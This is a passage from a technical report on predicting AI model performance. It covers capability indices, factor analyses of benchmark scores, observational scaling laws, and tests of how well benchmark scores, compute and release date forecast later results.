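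Epoch used to set the scale with WinoGrande. It now requires the benchmark difficulties to add up to zero and the slopes to have a geometric mean of 1, then stretches and shifts the result so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. These two models have no uncertainty range because their scores are fixed by definition.

A benchmark's slope measures how quickly scores rise as models improve, and it varies widely between benchmarks. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

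According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the ECI now draws on 59 benchmarks and covers 264 models. Before fitting, Epoch rescales scores so that random guessing scores zero. On a four-option test, where guessing earns 25%, a raw 70% becomes (70 − 25)/75 = 60%. Epoch also corrects for known faulty questions and uses each model's best score across reasoning settings. The ECI therefore reflects a model's best-scoring setting, which may perform better than the version most customers use.

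The ECI's current inputs include METR's time horizons, GDPval (a test of professional tasks) and the Remote Labor Index (a test of freelance projects). Using the index to predict any of these three results therefore partly uses the result to predict itself. A fair test would need a version of the index that excludes them. In the original paper, capability scores closely tracked time horizons without including them as an input.

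### How many factors there are

Epoch chose a single scale for simplicity, but other researchers have found between one and eight factors. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found a general factor that accounted for 66% of the variation in scores, compared with 40–50% in human intelligence tests, and a weaker factor for knowledge and reading. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor that accounted for 75%. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three factors, which were comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Maimon and colleagues found eight, including long-document comprehension, social and ethical judgment, and graduate-level reasoning.

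| Study | Models | Tests | How the researchers chose the number | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Parallel analysis, then comparison of fit | 1 general, 1 narrower |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Hull method | 3 |
| *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* | 4,395 | 19 | Parallel analysis | 5 |
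| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser's rule and an 85% threshold | 8 |

Part of the disagreement comes from using different rules for how many factors to keep. Kaiser's rule keeps every factor that accounts for more variation than one average benchmark, meaning its eigenvalue is above 1. In the invented table, the eigenvalues were 2.34, 0.46 and 0.20, so this rule keeps one factor. A rule that requires 85% of the variation keeps two, because the first accounts for only 78%. The Hull method, which Burnell and colleagues used, stops adding factors when another would no longer improve the fit enough to justify the added complexity.

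Parallel analysis compares the eigenvalues with those from random tables of the same size and keeps the dimensions that exceed chance. This matters a lot in small samples. In a random table of 60 models and 44 tests, the largest eigenvalue would typically be above 3, so Kaiser's rule could keep several dimensions of noise. With thousands of models, random tables have almost no pattern, so parallel analysis can pick up real but minor factors. Maimon and colleagues describe eight as a balance between statistical support, robustness and ease of interpretation, not as the one correct number.

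Even once the number of factors is settled, the factors are not unique, because an analyst can rotate them without changing how well they reproduce the correlations. One rotation gives a general factor and some contrasts, while another gives several narrower skills that correlate with each other. Burnell and colleagues allowed their factors to correlate, and the correlation between comprehension and reasoning was 0.51. Their three factors are therefore compatible with a general factor, though a weaker one than Ilić and Gignac found. The fit was also poor by the usual standards, as they expected with only 29 models.

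The choice of models and tests matters just as much. Burnell and colleagues studied models from the GPT-3 period, some of them instruction-tuned. The instruction-tuned models tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (correlation 0.44) but lower on the language modelling factor (−0.50), which came from text-prediction tests that measure something similar to pretraining loss. A leaderboard with only post-trained models and no text-prediction tests could not show this difference.

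Public leaderboards also contain many near-copies. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 entries and removed most of them because they were too similar to others. They got much the same results with larger samples. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) points out that many entries are modified versions of a few base models, which biases the apparent structure towards those model families.

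They compared six possible structures on more than 4,000 models, using answers to individual questions. A general factor plus an independent factor for each of the six benchmarks predicted held-out answers best, with an average error of 0.21. The error was 0.23 with a general factor alone and 0.22 with separate benchmark factors and no general one. These differences are small, so the general factor is a good summary here, but the evidence that it is needed for prediction is modest.

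### Whether model size explains the general factor

Kearns suspects that the dominant factor is mostly a stand-in for model size. In an ordinary factor analysis of the 19 tasks, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation explained by all the factors, and it rose with the number of parameters (R² = 0.47). Kearns then let model size influence the factors directly and related the factors to scores with an S-curve instead of a straight line. The three largest factors now had shares of 41%, 36% and 14%, and Kearns concluded that the single general factor was an illusion.

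The results support a weaker conclusion, because the S-curve broke up the dominant factor even without model size. With the S-curve alone, the shares were 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as with both. Kearns also subtracted from each score the part that model size predicts, and the average correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. The largest eigenvalue fell from 11.7 to 9.3 out of a total of 19, so it still accounted for about half of the variation.

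Model size contributes to the general factor, but most of the correlation between benchmark scores remains after accounting for it. Ilić and Gignac likewise found a correlation of only 0.54 between their general factor and the number of parameters. But parameter count doesn't capture training data or post-training, which could also raise all the scores together.

### The dimension on which Claude models stand apart

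Scores from modern frontier models also have a dominant component. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyzed benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, filling in missing scores from the five most similar models. The first principal component accounted for about half the variation, and its weights were all positive and fairly even.

The second component was only slightly larger than random data would produce. It had high weights on tests of computer use and office tasks, and negative weights on tests of vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch named it "Claudiness".

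Epoch AI later made separate scales for mathematics and software. Its *Domain-specific ECI* explains that these scales keep the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index but re-estimate each model's capability from the benchmarks in that field. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude models have nearly always scored above their general score in software. They have scored below it in mathematics, though Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within a point. A forecaster who used only the general index would tend to underestimate Claude at software work and overestimate it at mathematics.

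### An ability, or everything improving together

Claudiness bears on what the general factor is. The Epoch AI essay that introduced it describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and must be developed separately, but customers want all of them and developers have the money to provide them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

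The early history of language models supports the deep view. Training on largely unselected web text made them better than specialised systems at many language tasks they had not been specifically trained for. The correlations that remained after Kearns removed the effect of size also support this view, though less strongly. Anthropic's experience supports the contingent view, because the company concentrated on coding and computer use and its models did not become equally exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch considers this weak evidence and gives more weight to developers' large investments in specialised training data, which would be less necessary if one ability carried over to everything. Those investments are not decisive evidence either, since specialised training might itself improve performance on other tasks.

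Ilić and Gignac question whether high scores across many tests reflect intelligence, meaning the ability to solve new problems, or achievement, meaning expertise acquired from training on similar material. They leave the question open and avoid calling their factor "artificial general intelligence", partly because they had no tests of spatial ability. Their narrow range of tests may have made the general factor look stronger than it is.

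One way to separate shared progress from shared ability is to remove the effect of release date. Suppose two benchmarks correlate at 0.73 with each other and at 0.8 with release date. The correlation that remains at a fixed date is

(0.73 − 0.8 × 0.8)/(1 − 0.8²) = 0.25

In this invented example, most of the agreement between the benchmarks would come from newer models doing better on both. The remaining 0.25 would be what a capability score could add to a forecast based on release date. That remainder would still not prove that the benchmarks measure a single ability, because large and small models released on the same day also score differently on nearly every benchmark.

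Epoch suggests a more direct test: finding a benchmark of something unusual that no developer has trained for and checking whether the general factor predicts scores on it. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what the training data contained. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, so the well-known examples may not be typical. The answer matters most for work that developers have not yet targeted. In the deep world, a rising ECI would forecast improvement on that work too, but in the contingent world a forecaster would also need to know what developers plan to train for.

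## Fitting an observational scaling law

To forecast a result from a capability score, a forecaster has to know how the two are related. An observational scaling law is a curve that describes this relation across existing models from many developers. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto proposed the method in 2024 as a cheap alternative to ordinary scaling laws. Fitting an ordinary law requires training a series of models of increasing size, whereas anyone can fit an observational law to models that others have already trained and tested.

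### From benchmark scores to a prediction

The three researchers collected scores on eight benchmarks for 77 base models (pretrained models without instruction tuning) from 21 families. The benchmarks covered general knowledge (MMLU), mathematics (GSM8K), programming (HumanEval), common sense (ARC-C, HellaSwag and Winogrande), truthfulness (TruthfulQA) and multilingual ability (XWinograd).

They then used principal component analysis to reduce the eight scores to three components. The first was roughly a weighted average of all the benchmarks and accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. The second emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third mainly programming. Together the three accounted for about 97%.

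The third step is to fit a sigmoid from the components to the target task:

P = β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α

Y = (1 − h) + hσ(P)

S₁, S₂ and S₃ are a model's scores on the three components, and Y is its accuracy on the target task, from 0 to 1. The weights β₁, β₂ and β₃ and the constant α are the values that minimise the squared error across the models. The lowest possible accuracy is 1 − h. The fitted value of h must lie between 0.8 and 1, and it was 1 in most of the experiments.

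Suppose the weights are 3, 2 and 1, the constant is −0.3 and h is 1. A model with component scores of 0.5, 0.1 and −0.2 then has a fitted value of

P = 3 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.1 + 1 × (−0.2) − 0.3 = 1.2

and a predicted accuracy of σ(1.2) = 0.77.

This prediction doesn't use training compute, though the method assumes that each component follows a separate straight line in log compute for each family. The weights in the formula for P are the same for every family, so two models with the same component scores should do equally well on the task, even if they come from different families. This assumption lets a forecaster fit one curve to models from 21 families.

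Within model families, the first component rose linearly with log compute, with an R² above 0.9. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because many families have only a few models, and any three evenly spaced points that rise from left to right give an R² of at least 0.75. The other two components followed compute less closely.

### Equivalent compute

The fitted value P has no natural unit, so Ruan and colleagues convert it into the compute that a reference family would need to do equally well. They chose Llama 2. For its models they fit the line P = w log₁₀ C + b, where w is the slope and b the intercept, and then solve for compute:

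log₁₀ C = (P − b)/w

In an invented example with a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of −17.6, a fitted value of 1.2 gives (1.2 + 17.6)/0.8 = 23.5. The model is therefore equivalent to a Llama 2 model trained with 10^23.5 FLOP (about 3.2×10^23). If its developer used 10^23 FLOP, the training was about three times as efficient as Llama 2's for this task. The conversion restates the predicted accuracy in a more familiar unit without changing it.

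One of the published formulas predicts accuracy on GSM8K when the prompt asks for chain of thought, meaning that the model writes out its reasoning before answering. Expressed in benchmark scores between 0 and 1, it is

P = 5.03 MMLU + 2.04 ARC-C − 0.10 HellaSwag + 0.96 Winogrande + 1.75 TruthfulQA − 2.39 XWinograd + 2.58 HumanEval − 4.77

GSM8K is missing from the inputs because it is the target. For Llama 2, w is 2.04 and b is −5.53, with compute in units of 10^21 FLOP. Putting three models' scores into the formula gives these results:

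| Model | Actual training compute | Predicted accuracy | Llama 2-equivalent compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPT-7B | 4.2×10^22 | 8% | 3.2×10^22 |
| Phi-2 | 2.3×10^22 | 69% | 1.3×10^24 |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.4×10^23 | 60% | 8.2×10^23 |

Phi-2 used about half as much compute as MPT-7B, so a forecast from compute alone would have placed it below MPT-7B. But Phi-2's equivalent compute is about 56 times its actual compute. It was also an outlier in the original analysis. Its developers trained it on synthetic text, and its compute figure excludes the compute another model used to write that text.

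The individual weights are harder to interpret because the benchmarks are so strongly correlated that weight can shift between them with little effect on the predictions. The negative weight on XWinograd, for example, doesn't mean that multilingual ability makes a model worse at arithmetic.

### Predicting stronger models from weaker ones

Ruan and colleagues tested the method by fitting the curves to weaker models and predicting the performance of stronger ones. They split the models at the compute of Llama 2 7B, 8.4×10^22 FLOP, which put 47 models in the fitting set and 30 in the test set. The largest test model used 75 times that much compute. They also derived the components from only the weaker models, so no information about the test models could leak into the fit.

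The hardest targets were four "emergent" tasks: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit numbers. In earlier studies, accuracy on these tasks stayed near chance and then jumped as models grew. For the two arithmetic tasks, the researchers cut the compute limit to a quarter and dropped GSM8K from the inputs, because otherwise many of the weaker models would already have scored nearly perfectly.

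Predictions from the three components had a much lower squared error than predictions from training compute, and predictions from parameter count had the highest error. The researchers also varied the share of models held out from 60% to 5%. In seven of eight such comparisons, the components had a much lower total error than either compute or parameter count.

These results suggest the jumps are steep but smooth curves. The fitted curve for subtraction rises from 6% to 94% accuracy as Llama 2-equivalent compute increases tenfold, from 1.3×10^22 to 1.3×10^23 FLOP. In a family where each model uses ten times the compute of the one before, one model would fail and the next would succeed. With dozens of models from many families, some score in between, which makes the shape of the curve visible.

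The method still needs benchmarks that are relevant to the task being predicted. It only roughly predicted the rise in performance on another task, transliterating words into the phonetic alphabet. The researchers suspect that none of the eight benchmarks covers that ability well.

They also predicted how much a prompting technique would help stronger models, by fitting one curve to scores with the technique and another to scores without it. The table shows what the published curves imply for GSM8K. Self-consistency means sampling several chains of thought and taking the most common answer.

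| Llama 2-equivalent compute | Plain prompt | Chain of thought | With self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 7% | 19% | 20% |
| 10^24 FLOP | 18% | 64% | 70% |

Chain of thought adds 12 points at the lower level and 46 at the higher one. Someone who tested it only on small models would have greatly underestimated its effect. Here too, the components predicted the stronger models' results better than compute did.

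However, compute predicted performance on BIG-Bench Hard fairly well. The researchers think averaging over many tasks cancels out each task's peculiarities, which would also explain why Owen found overall accuracy much easier to predict from compute than accuracy on individual tasks. Benchmark scores may therefore improve forecasts most when the target is narrow.

Predictions that used more than two components were reliably better than those from compute, and those that used three were the most consistent. A single scale such as the ECI might not have done as well on these tasks.

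### Predictions registered in advance

Ruan and colleagues chose to use three components partly because of how well they predicted performance, so the test models weren't entirely independent of the method. To guard against this, they published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and promised to check them on later models. By 1 September they had 20 new models from eight families, including Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2 72B.

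The predictions for the emergent tasks stayed accurate. The predictions for GSM8K with a plain prompt were somewhat off, though still better than those based on compute. This test is stronger evidence than the original split, because nobody could have adjusted the formulas to fit models that did not yet exist. But it covered only four months, and the new models were broadly similar to the old ones.

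Each prediction also required the new model's benchmark scores, so the test concerned judging an existing model, not forecasting a future one.

### Predicting GPT-4 as an agent

An AI agent works through a task in many steps, using tools and reacting to the results. The researchers predicted models' overall scores on two collections of agent tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard, from their scores on ordinary benchmarks. They held out the top 10% of models, which were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 alone on AgentBoard. The predictions for these held-out models were accurate, even though the models used for fitting scored more than ten percentage points lower.

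This is the result most relevant to real work, but it rests on very few test models. When the researchers held out the top 20% on AgentBench instead, the curve somewhat underestimated them. The two fitted formulas both give programming the most weight but differ on other skills. The weight on MMLU is 2.34 for AgentBench and −0.10 for AgentBoard, while the weight on GSM8K is −0.42 for AgentBench and 2.28 for AgentBoard. The developers of GPT-4 and Claude 2 had not disclosed their training compute, so the test had no compute baseline and cannot show whether benchmark scores predict agent performance better than compute does.

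All of these models are now old, and none was a reasoning model. Every target, including the agent tasks, was a benchmark, so the results are not direct evidence about adoption, productivity or harm. Leaked questions could also affect the results, and the method does not correct for them. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that training on the test task can make performance look more predictable than it is and mix in effects of the models' release dates.

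### Predicting a model before its training

A developer deciding whether to train a large model has no benchmark scores for it. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, address this by predicting a model's skills from its planned size and training data. For family i and skill k,

skill = aᵢₖ + bₖ log N + cₖ log D + dₖ (log N)(log D)

where N and D again stand for parameters and training tokens. The slopes bₖ, cₖ and dₖ are the same for all families. Only aᵢₖ, the family's efficiency, is its own, and a single small model from the family is enough to estimate it. A weighted sum of the skills then gives each benchmark score through an S-shaped curve.

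This formula allows model size and data to have different effects, unlike a law based on total compute. In the fitted version, reasoning depended mainly on parameter count, while knowledge depended strongly on both parameters and data. Instruction tuning greatly improved instruction following but had no consistent effect on knowledge.

The researchers tested Sloth on 12 benchmarks by showing it only the smallest model in a family and having it predict the larger models' scores. Its errors were often lower than those of the alternatives, which included predicting principal components from compute. But a version that used model size and training data without any shared skills had errors that were similar or higher, so much of Sloth's accuracy may come from treating size and data separately, and less from the correlations between benchmarks.

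The researchers also left out Llama 3 70B, predicted its skills, and used them to estimate its programming score fairly accurately. For agent tasks, they had to drop the family-specific term to avoid overfitting. Sloth's inputs for a future model are closely related to training compute, and benchmark scores contribute mainly by showing how efficient the developer is. Sloth usually can't make predictions for a developer that has released no models.

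### Tasks that do not scale smoothly

All these methods assume that task results follow a regular curve. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked this for 46 tasks from an earlier study that predicted accuracy from pretraining loss. Accuracy improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, it fell as loss improved, changed direction, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or was too noisy to classify.

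Results also depended on details of the set-up. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, accuracy rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another. On a conversational question-answering test, the text used to measure loss determined which of two training datasets looked better.

This is a serious problem for forecasts based on loss, but it affects observational scaling laws less directly. Lourie and colleagues count sudden jumps as irregular because they are hard to extrapolate, but a sigmoid can represent them. Component scores also capture differences in training data that loss misses. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) finds that models with the same loss have similar abilities as long as the mix of training data stays fixed, even if their architectures differ. Models from different developers don't meet that condition. A sigmoid based on one overall capability score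 still couldn't fit a task on which accuracy rises and then falls.

A more flexible method may predict some of the irregularity. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed curve with a neural network that receives a model's earlier accuracies and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic scaling laws. The method requires access to a model's training checkpoints, so outsiders cannot use it on closed models.

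### Reasoning models and newer agents

The benchmarks in the original method have also become less informative. *APTBench* (2025) compared base models' scores on MMLU, GSM8K and a programming test with the agent scores of their instruction-tuned versions, and found little correlation. Most of the MMLU and GSM8K scores were between 80 and 90, too close together to distinguish the models. Post-training for agent work could also weaken the correlation, because base models are tested before that training takes place.

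*PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) got better results by choosing individual questions. From nearly 60,000 questions in 19 ordinary benchmarks, it selects the 100 that best predict scores on an agent benchmark. The researchers tested it on 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, holding out one model at a time. Across four agent benchmarks, the average error was 3.8 points, and the method picked the better of two models 84% of the time.

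SWE-bench Verified had the smallest error, at 2.1 points, but also the lowest rank correlation, at 0.67. Small errors are easier to achieve when the models' true scores are close together. Many of the questions selected to predict scores on this text-only programming benchmark were visual puzzles, so they may just be a convenient way to tell these 14 models apart, and the pattern could fail to hold for a new kind of model. Song and colleagues recommend refreshing the set of models regularly for this reason.

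Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, tested how well data from earlier models predicts the scores of later ones. Their table covers 84 models, 51 of them reasoning models, and 133 benchmarks, with 77% of the scores missing. Two factors predicted hidden scores best, whereas three components had worked best in 2024. For each of 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.1, they fitted the method only to earlier models, revealed a few of the new model's scores and predicted the rest. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten.

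Part of that improvement comes from the scoring method, which counts the revealed scores as predictions with zero error. For a model with 25 scores, revealing ten sets 40% of the errors to zero. The result with one known score is the least affected, and it suggests that the low-dimensional pattern still held after reasoning models arrived, though with sizeable errors.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Scaling*, studied agents that work on research and engineering tasks for hours. They extracted five components from 29 benchmarks and used them to predict how well a model starts on a type of task and how quickly it improves. They fitted the curves to the early part of each run and predicted the later part, for ten models and 71 tasks. The RMSE was 2.31 points with the components, 2.52 with a separate curve for each model, and 3.10 when assuming no further improvement.

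Benchmark scores thus improved the forecast by 0.21 points once the early results were known. This gain is small, and each type of task had only four or five models, so a different selection of models could change it. The test also concerned later progress by models already in the data.

These three studies compared their methods mainly with other ways of using scores. They do not show whether scores predict the performance of reasoning models and agents better than training compute or release date does. Pimpale and colleagues made that comparison directly, but for an earlier group of models.

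## Testing benchmark scores against compute and release date

Pimpale and colleagues compared four predictors of a model's score on a benchmark: its release date, its training compute (scaled to correct for small models trained on extra data), the first principal component of its scores on other benchmarks, and its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena. Chatbot Arena is a website where users see two models' answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one.

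The data covered 38 models from a public leaderboard of open models. The targets were six benchmarks: IFEval, BIG-Bench Hard, the hardest MATH problems, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR (a test of multi-step reasoning).

### Predicting models that already have scores

The researchers fitted a sigmoid for each predictor using earlier models and tested it on later ones. They left the target benchmark out of the principal component and calculated the component's weights from the earlier models only.

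| Predictor | RMSE (scores from 0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| First principal component | 0.068 |
| Chatbot Arena Elo | 0.080 |
| Log training compute | 0.102 |
| Release date | 0.146 |

The component's typical error was 6.8 percentage points, a third smaller than compute's and less than half of release date's. The test was fairly favorable to compute, since developers of open models usually publish the sizes of their models and training data. Elo also beat compute, although it is based on users' votes rather than test questions.

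However, all six targets are question-and-answer tests, so the component could draw on five similar tests. The researchers also tested each predictor alone, and a formula using both compute and release date would have been harder to beat. Scores predicted better than either compute or release date, but the researchers did not measure how much scores would add to the two combined.

### Forecasting frontier models

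In a second test, the researchers forecast the performance of frontier models from only a release date or an amount of compute. They compared forecasting it directly with forecasting it indirectly, through either the component or Elo.

| Method | RMSE starting from compute | RMSE starting from date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through the first component | 0.105 | 0.082 |

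Release date was the worst predictor in the first test, but the best forecast here starts from it, because the first test included every model and this one included only the frontier. Suppose a developer releases three models on the same day, and they score 40%, 60% and 80%. A curve based on date gives the same prediction for all three, so its RMSE is at least 16 points. A forecast of the frontier only has to predict the 80%. Date predicts the frontier much better because the best available score tends to rise steadily.

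But release date was more accurate than compute only in the indirect forecasts, where going through the first component cut its error by a third. Those forecasts didn't use the future models' scores, so the gain came from a better estimate of the curve.

Going through Elo made the forecasts from compute much worse, so an intermediate score doesn't always help. Users may vote for improvements that come from post-training, which pretraining compute doesn't measure, but the result could also be noise. Each test group had few frontier models, and some covered only two months. The two columns may also cover different models, because a model can be on the frontier for its date without being on the frontier for its compute. The small difference between 0.119 and 0.125 therefore means little.

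### How the January 2026 forecasts turned out

Pimpale and colleagues then forecast how well AI agents would perform in January 2026. They used release date to predict models' Elo ratings, then used those ratings to predict agents' performance. This method ranked second in their test, but they chose it because developers no longer published the training compute of most frontier models, while nearly all of those models had Elo ratings.

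The researchers ran 17 models on SWE-bench Verified and on Cybench, a set of professional cybersecurity competition tasks. Each model got two command shells, a file editor and a limit of 50 messages. The low-elicitation forecast used only these runs. The high-elicitation forecast added the best results on public leaderboards, where other teams had often tuned the tools and prompts to the benchmark. For RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, they used METR's scores for eight models. A score of 0 matches the performance of the starting code, and 1 matches that of a human expert.

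Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the best published results at the end of 2025 and the median forecasts from a survey of 421 people taken about a year earlier.

| Benchmark | Low elicitation | High elicitation | Survey median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.1 | 1.13 |

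The high-elicitation forecast was 6 points too high for SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low for Cybench. The low-elicitation forecasts were off by 27 points on both, but the comparison is unfair because they were for a simple set-up, while the published results came from the best set-ups.

The forecast for SWE-bench Verified looks more accurate over a slightly longer period. Pimpale and colleagues expected the best agents to reach 90% around March 2026. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) lists a score of 93.9% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April.

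The forecast for RE-Bench was the worst. The best score at the end of 2024 was 0.61, so the forecast of 0.73 implied a rise of 0.12. The actual rise was 0.52, though this result comes from Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven problems, so it is not exactly comparable. Pimpale and colleagues had expected agents to match the human expert around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. The actual date fell inside the interval, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because the interval spans nearly eight years.

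The researchers had warned that their forecasts could be too low because almost all their data came from before reasoning models. The results for Cybench and RE-Bench fit that warning. The survey's median was slightly further off than the high-elicitation forecast on the first two benchmarks and far closer on RE-Bench, so the statistical method had no clear advantage over informed guessing. The results also can't show whether using Elo as an intermediate step helped, because the researchers made no forecasts for these benchmarks from date alone.

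### Predicting benchmarks that resemble paid work

Zhu tested newer models, including reasoning models, on twelve benchmarks, four of which were closer to economic use: GDPval (professional tasks), Terminal-Bench v2.1 (command-line work), τ²-Bench (using software tools to help a simulated customer) and τ³-Banking (multi-step banking requests).

Zhu predicted each benchmark's scores from the other eleven benchmarks, using the 96 configurations with complete scores. To test the predictions, Zhu divided the configurations into five groups and predicted each group's scores with a formula fitted to the other four groups. The table gives averages for the four economic benchmarks, with errors in standard deviations of the score being predicted.

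| Predictors | RMSE | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Release timing and model scale | 0.741 | 0.459 |
| Mean score on the other benchmarks | 0.474 | 0.771 |
| First factor alone | 0.950 | 0.110 |
| Three factors | 0.433 | 0.808 |
| Three factors plus model covariates | 0.438 | 0.800 |

A simple average of the other scores predicted far better than timing and scale. The last row comes close to a test of incremental validity because its covariates include timing and scale. Adding benchmark scores to these covariates raised R² from 0.459 to 0.800, but adding the covariates to benchmark scores gave no improvement.

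The baseline could have been stronger. It didn't include training compute as a predictor, and its scale variable was often missing because developers don't publish the parameter counts of most frontier models. Its error also rose from 0.521 on the data used to fit it to 0.741 on new data, which is a sign of overfitting that a larger sample would reduce.

The scores had an advantage too, because the eleven predictors always included the other three economic benchmarks. When the target was Terminal-Bench v2.1, they also included Terminal-Bench Hard, a closely related test that Zhu classed as scientific coding. Zhu did not run a stricter test that held out all four economic benchmarks at once, so the 0.771 doesn't show how well academic tests alone would predict work-like ones. Unlike Pimpale and colleagues' test, Zhu's could also use results from newer models to predict those of older ones.

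The three factors predicted GDPval scores especially well, with an R² of 0.88. The models furthest from their predicted scores included Grok 4.3 in its non-reasoning setting, which did 1.14 standard deviations better than predicted, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which did worse.

### The general factor and release date

Zhu set four hypotheses and their thresholds before the analysis. One was that a single factor would dominate, and it did. The first eigenvalue was 9.53 out of a total of 12, where random data would rarely exceed 1.79. The second was 0.91, below the 1.57 that random data can reach, so parallel analysis kept one factor. When Zhu extracted three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the shared variation.

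That first factor followed release date with an R² of 0.505, so about half of what it measured was the general improvement of models over time. When Zhu removed the linear effect of date from every benchmark and repeated the analysis, the first factor's share fell to 59.6%.

The drop was 14.9 percentage points, just under the threshold of 15, so Zhu reported that part of the hypothesis as failed. The uncertainty matters more than the threshold, because the 95% interval ran from −5.3 to 32.7 points. The drop was 24.1 points when the data had one row per model instead of one per reasoning setting.

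Zhu could check training compute for only 58 models. For these, removing the effect of date lowered the first factor's share by 16.5 points, while removing the effects of date and compute together lowered it by 9.3. Zhu attributes this to overlap between date and compute, since newer models are also larger. The share is also a ratio, so it can rise when the smaller factors shrink, which makes this result weak evidence about what compute adds.

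Benchmark scores are linked to release date, so a leaderboard that ranks models released months apart mostly puts them in order of age. Zhu therefore advises buyers choosing between current models to compare those released at about the same time.

### One score or several

The four economic benchmarks did not form their own factor under the rule Zhu set in advance. In a three-factor model with the effect of date removed, all four loaded mainly on the same factor, but the factors correlated strongly with each other and the individual loadings were uncertain.

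Three factors nevertheless predicted the economic benchmarks better than the mean score did. The average squared error fell by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). The improvement was clear for three of the four benchmarks and uncertain for τ²-Bench. The average improvement was larger for the eight other benchmarks (0.048), so the extra information was not specific to economic work. It was also small. Moving from timing and scale to the mean score raised R² by 0.31, while moving from the mean score to three factors raised it by only 0.04.

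The first factor alone gave a surprisingly poor result (R² = 0.110) given how dominant it was, probably because of how Zhu calculated the factor scores. When factors correlate, Zhu's formula in effect subtracts from each one the part that the others predict. Suppose two skills correlate at 0.7. One model is 2 standard deviations above average in both, and another is 1 above average in the first skill and average in the second. After the subtraction, the stronger model scores 2 − 0.7 × 2 = 0.6 on the first skill and the weaker one scores 1. The subtraction removes most of the general ability from each score, and a formula can recover it only by using all the factors together. The mean score is therefore a much better test of a single number's predictive power.

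The same calculation may explain why three factors predicted better than the mean score with some methods but not others. They did better with two linear methods, which add up weighted inputs. Zhu also tried two methods based on decision trees, which divide the models into groups by whether an input is above or below a threshold. With these, three factors did worse than the mean score on all four economic benchmarks, and the average squared error rose by 0.23 with one method and 0.18 with the other. A tree can easily divide models by a single general score, but it needs many more divisions to rebuild that score from three inputs, and 96 configurations are too few to estimate them well. The linear methods had lower errors overall, so their result deserves more weight, but a forecaster with few models risks little by using the mean score.

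### A protocol for new benchmarks

Zhu proposes two tests of whether a new benchmark measures something that existing ones miss. Both tests require only a table of scores and release dates.

The structural test first removes the effect of release date from every benchmark's scores. It then fits a factor model that allows correlated factors and checks whether the new benchmark separates from the general factor. The predictive test holds out the new benchmark and predicts its scores from the other benchmarks, once using their mean score and once using several factors re-estimated for each group of models. A benchmark passes if the several factors predict it better than the mean score does and the interval for the improvement excludes zero.

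In Zhu's view, a benchmark that passes both tests measures a new construct. One that passes only the predictive test, as the economic benchmarks did, shares some structure with the other benchmarks beyond general ability. One that fails both is another measure of general AI progress.

A benchmark that measured an ability no existing benchmark measures would fail the predictive test, because neither the mean score nor several factors would predict its results. Zhu accepts that such a benchmark needs comparison with some outcome outside the leaderboard. The other benchmarks need the same comparison if the aim is to forecast real-world impact, because both tests only compare benchmarks with each other.

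### From capability scores to time horizons

Time horizons are also benchmark results, but METR expresses them in units of time, which are easier to interpret, and measures them on tasks that can take people hours. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line to predict the logarithm of the time horizon from capability scores, using a random 60% of the models METR had measured. On the remaining 40%, the line had an R² of 0.85.

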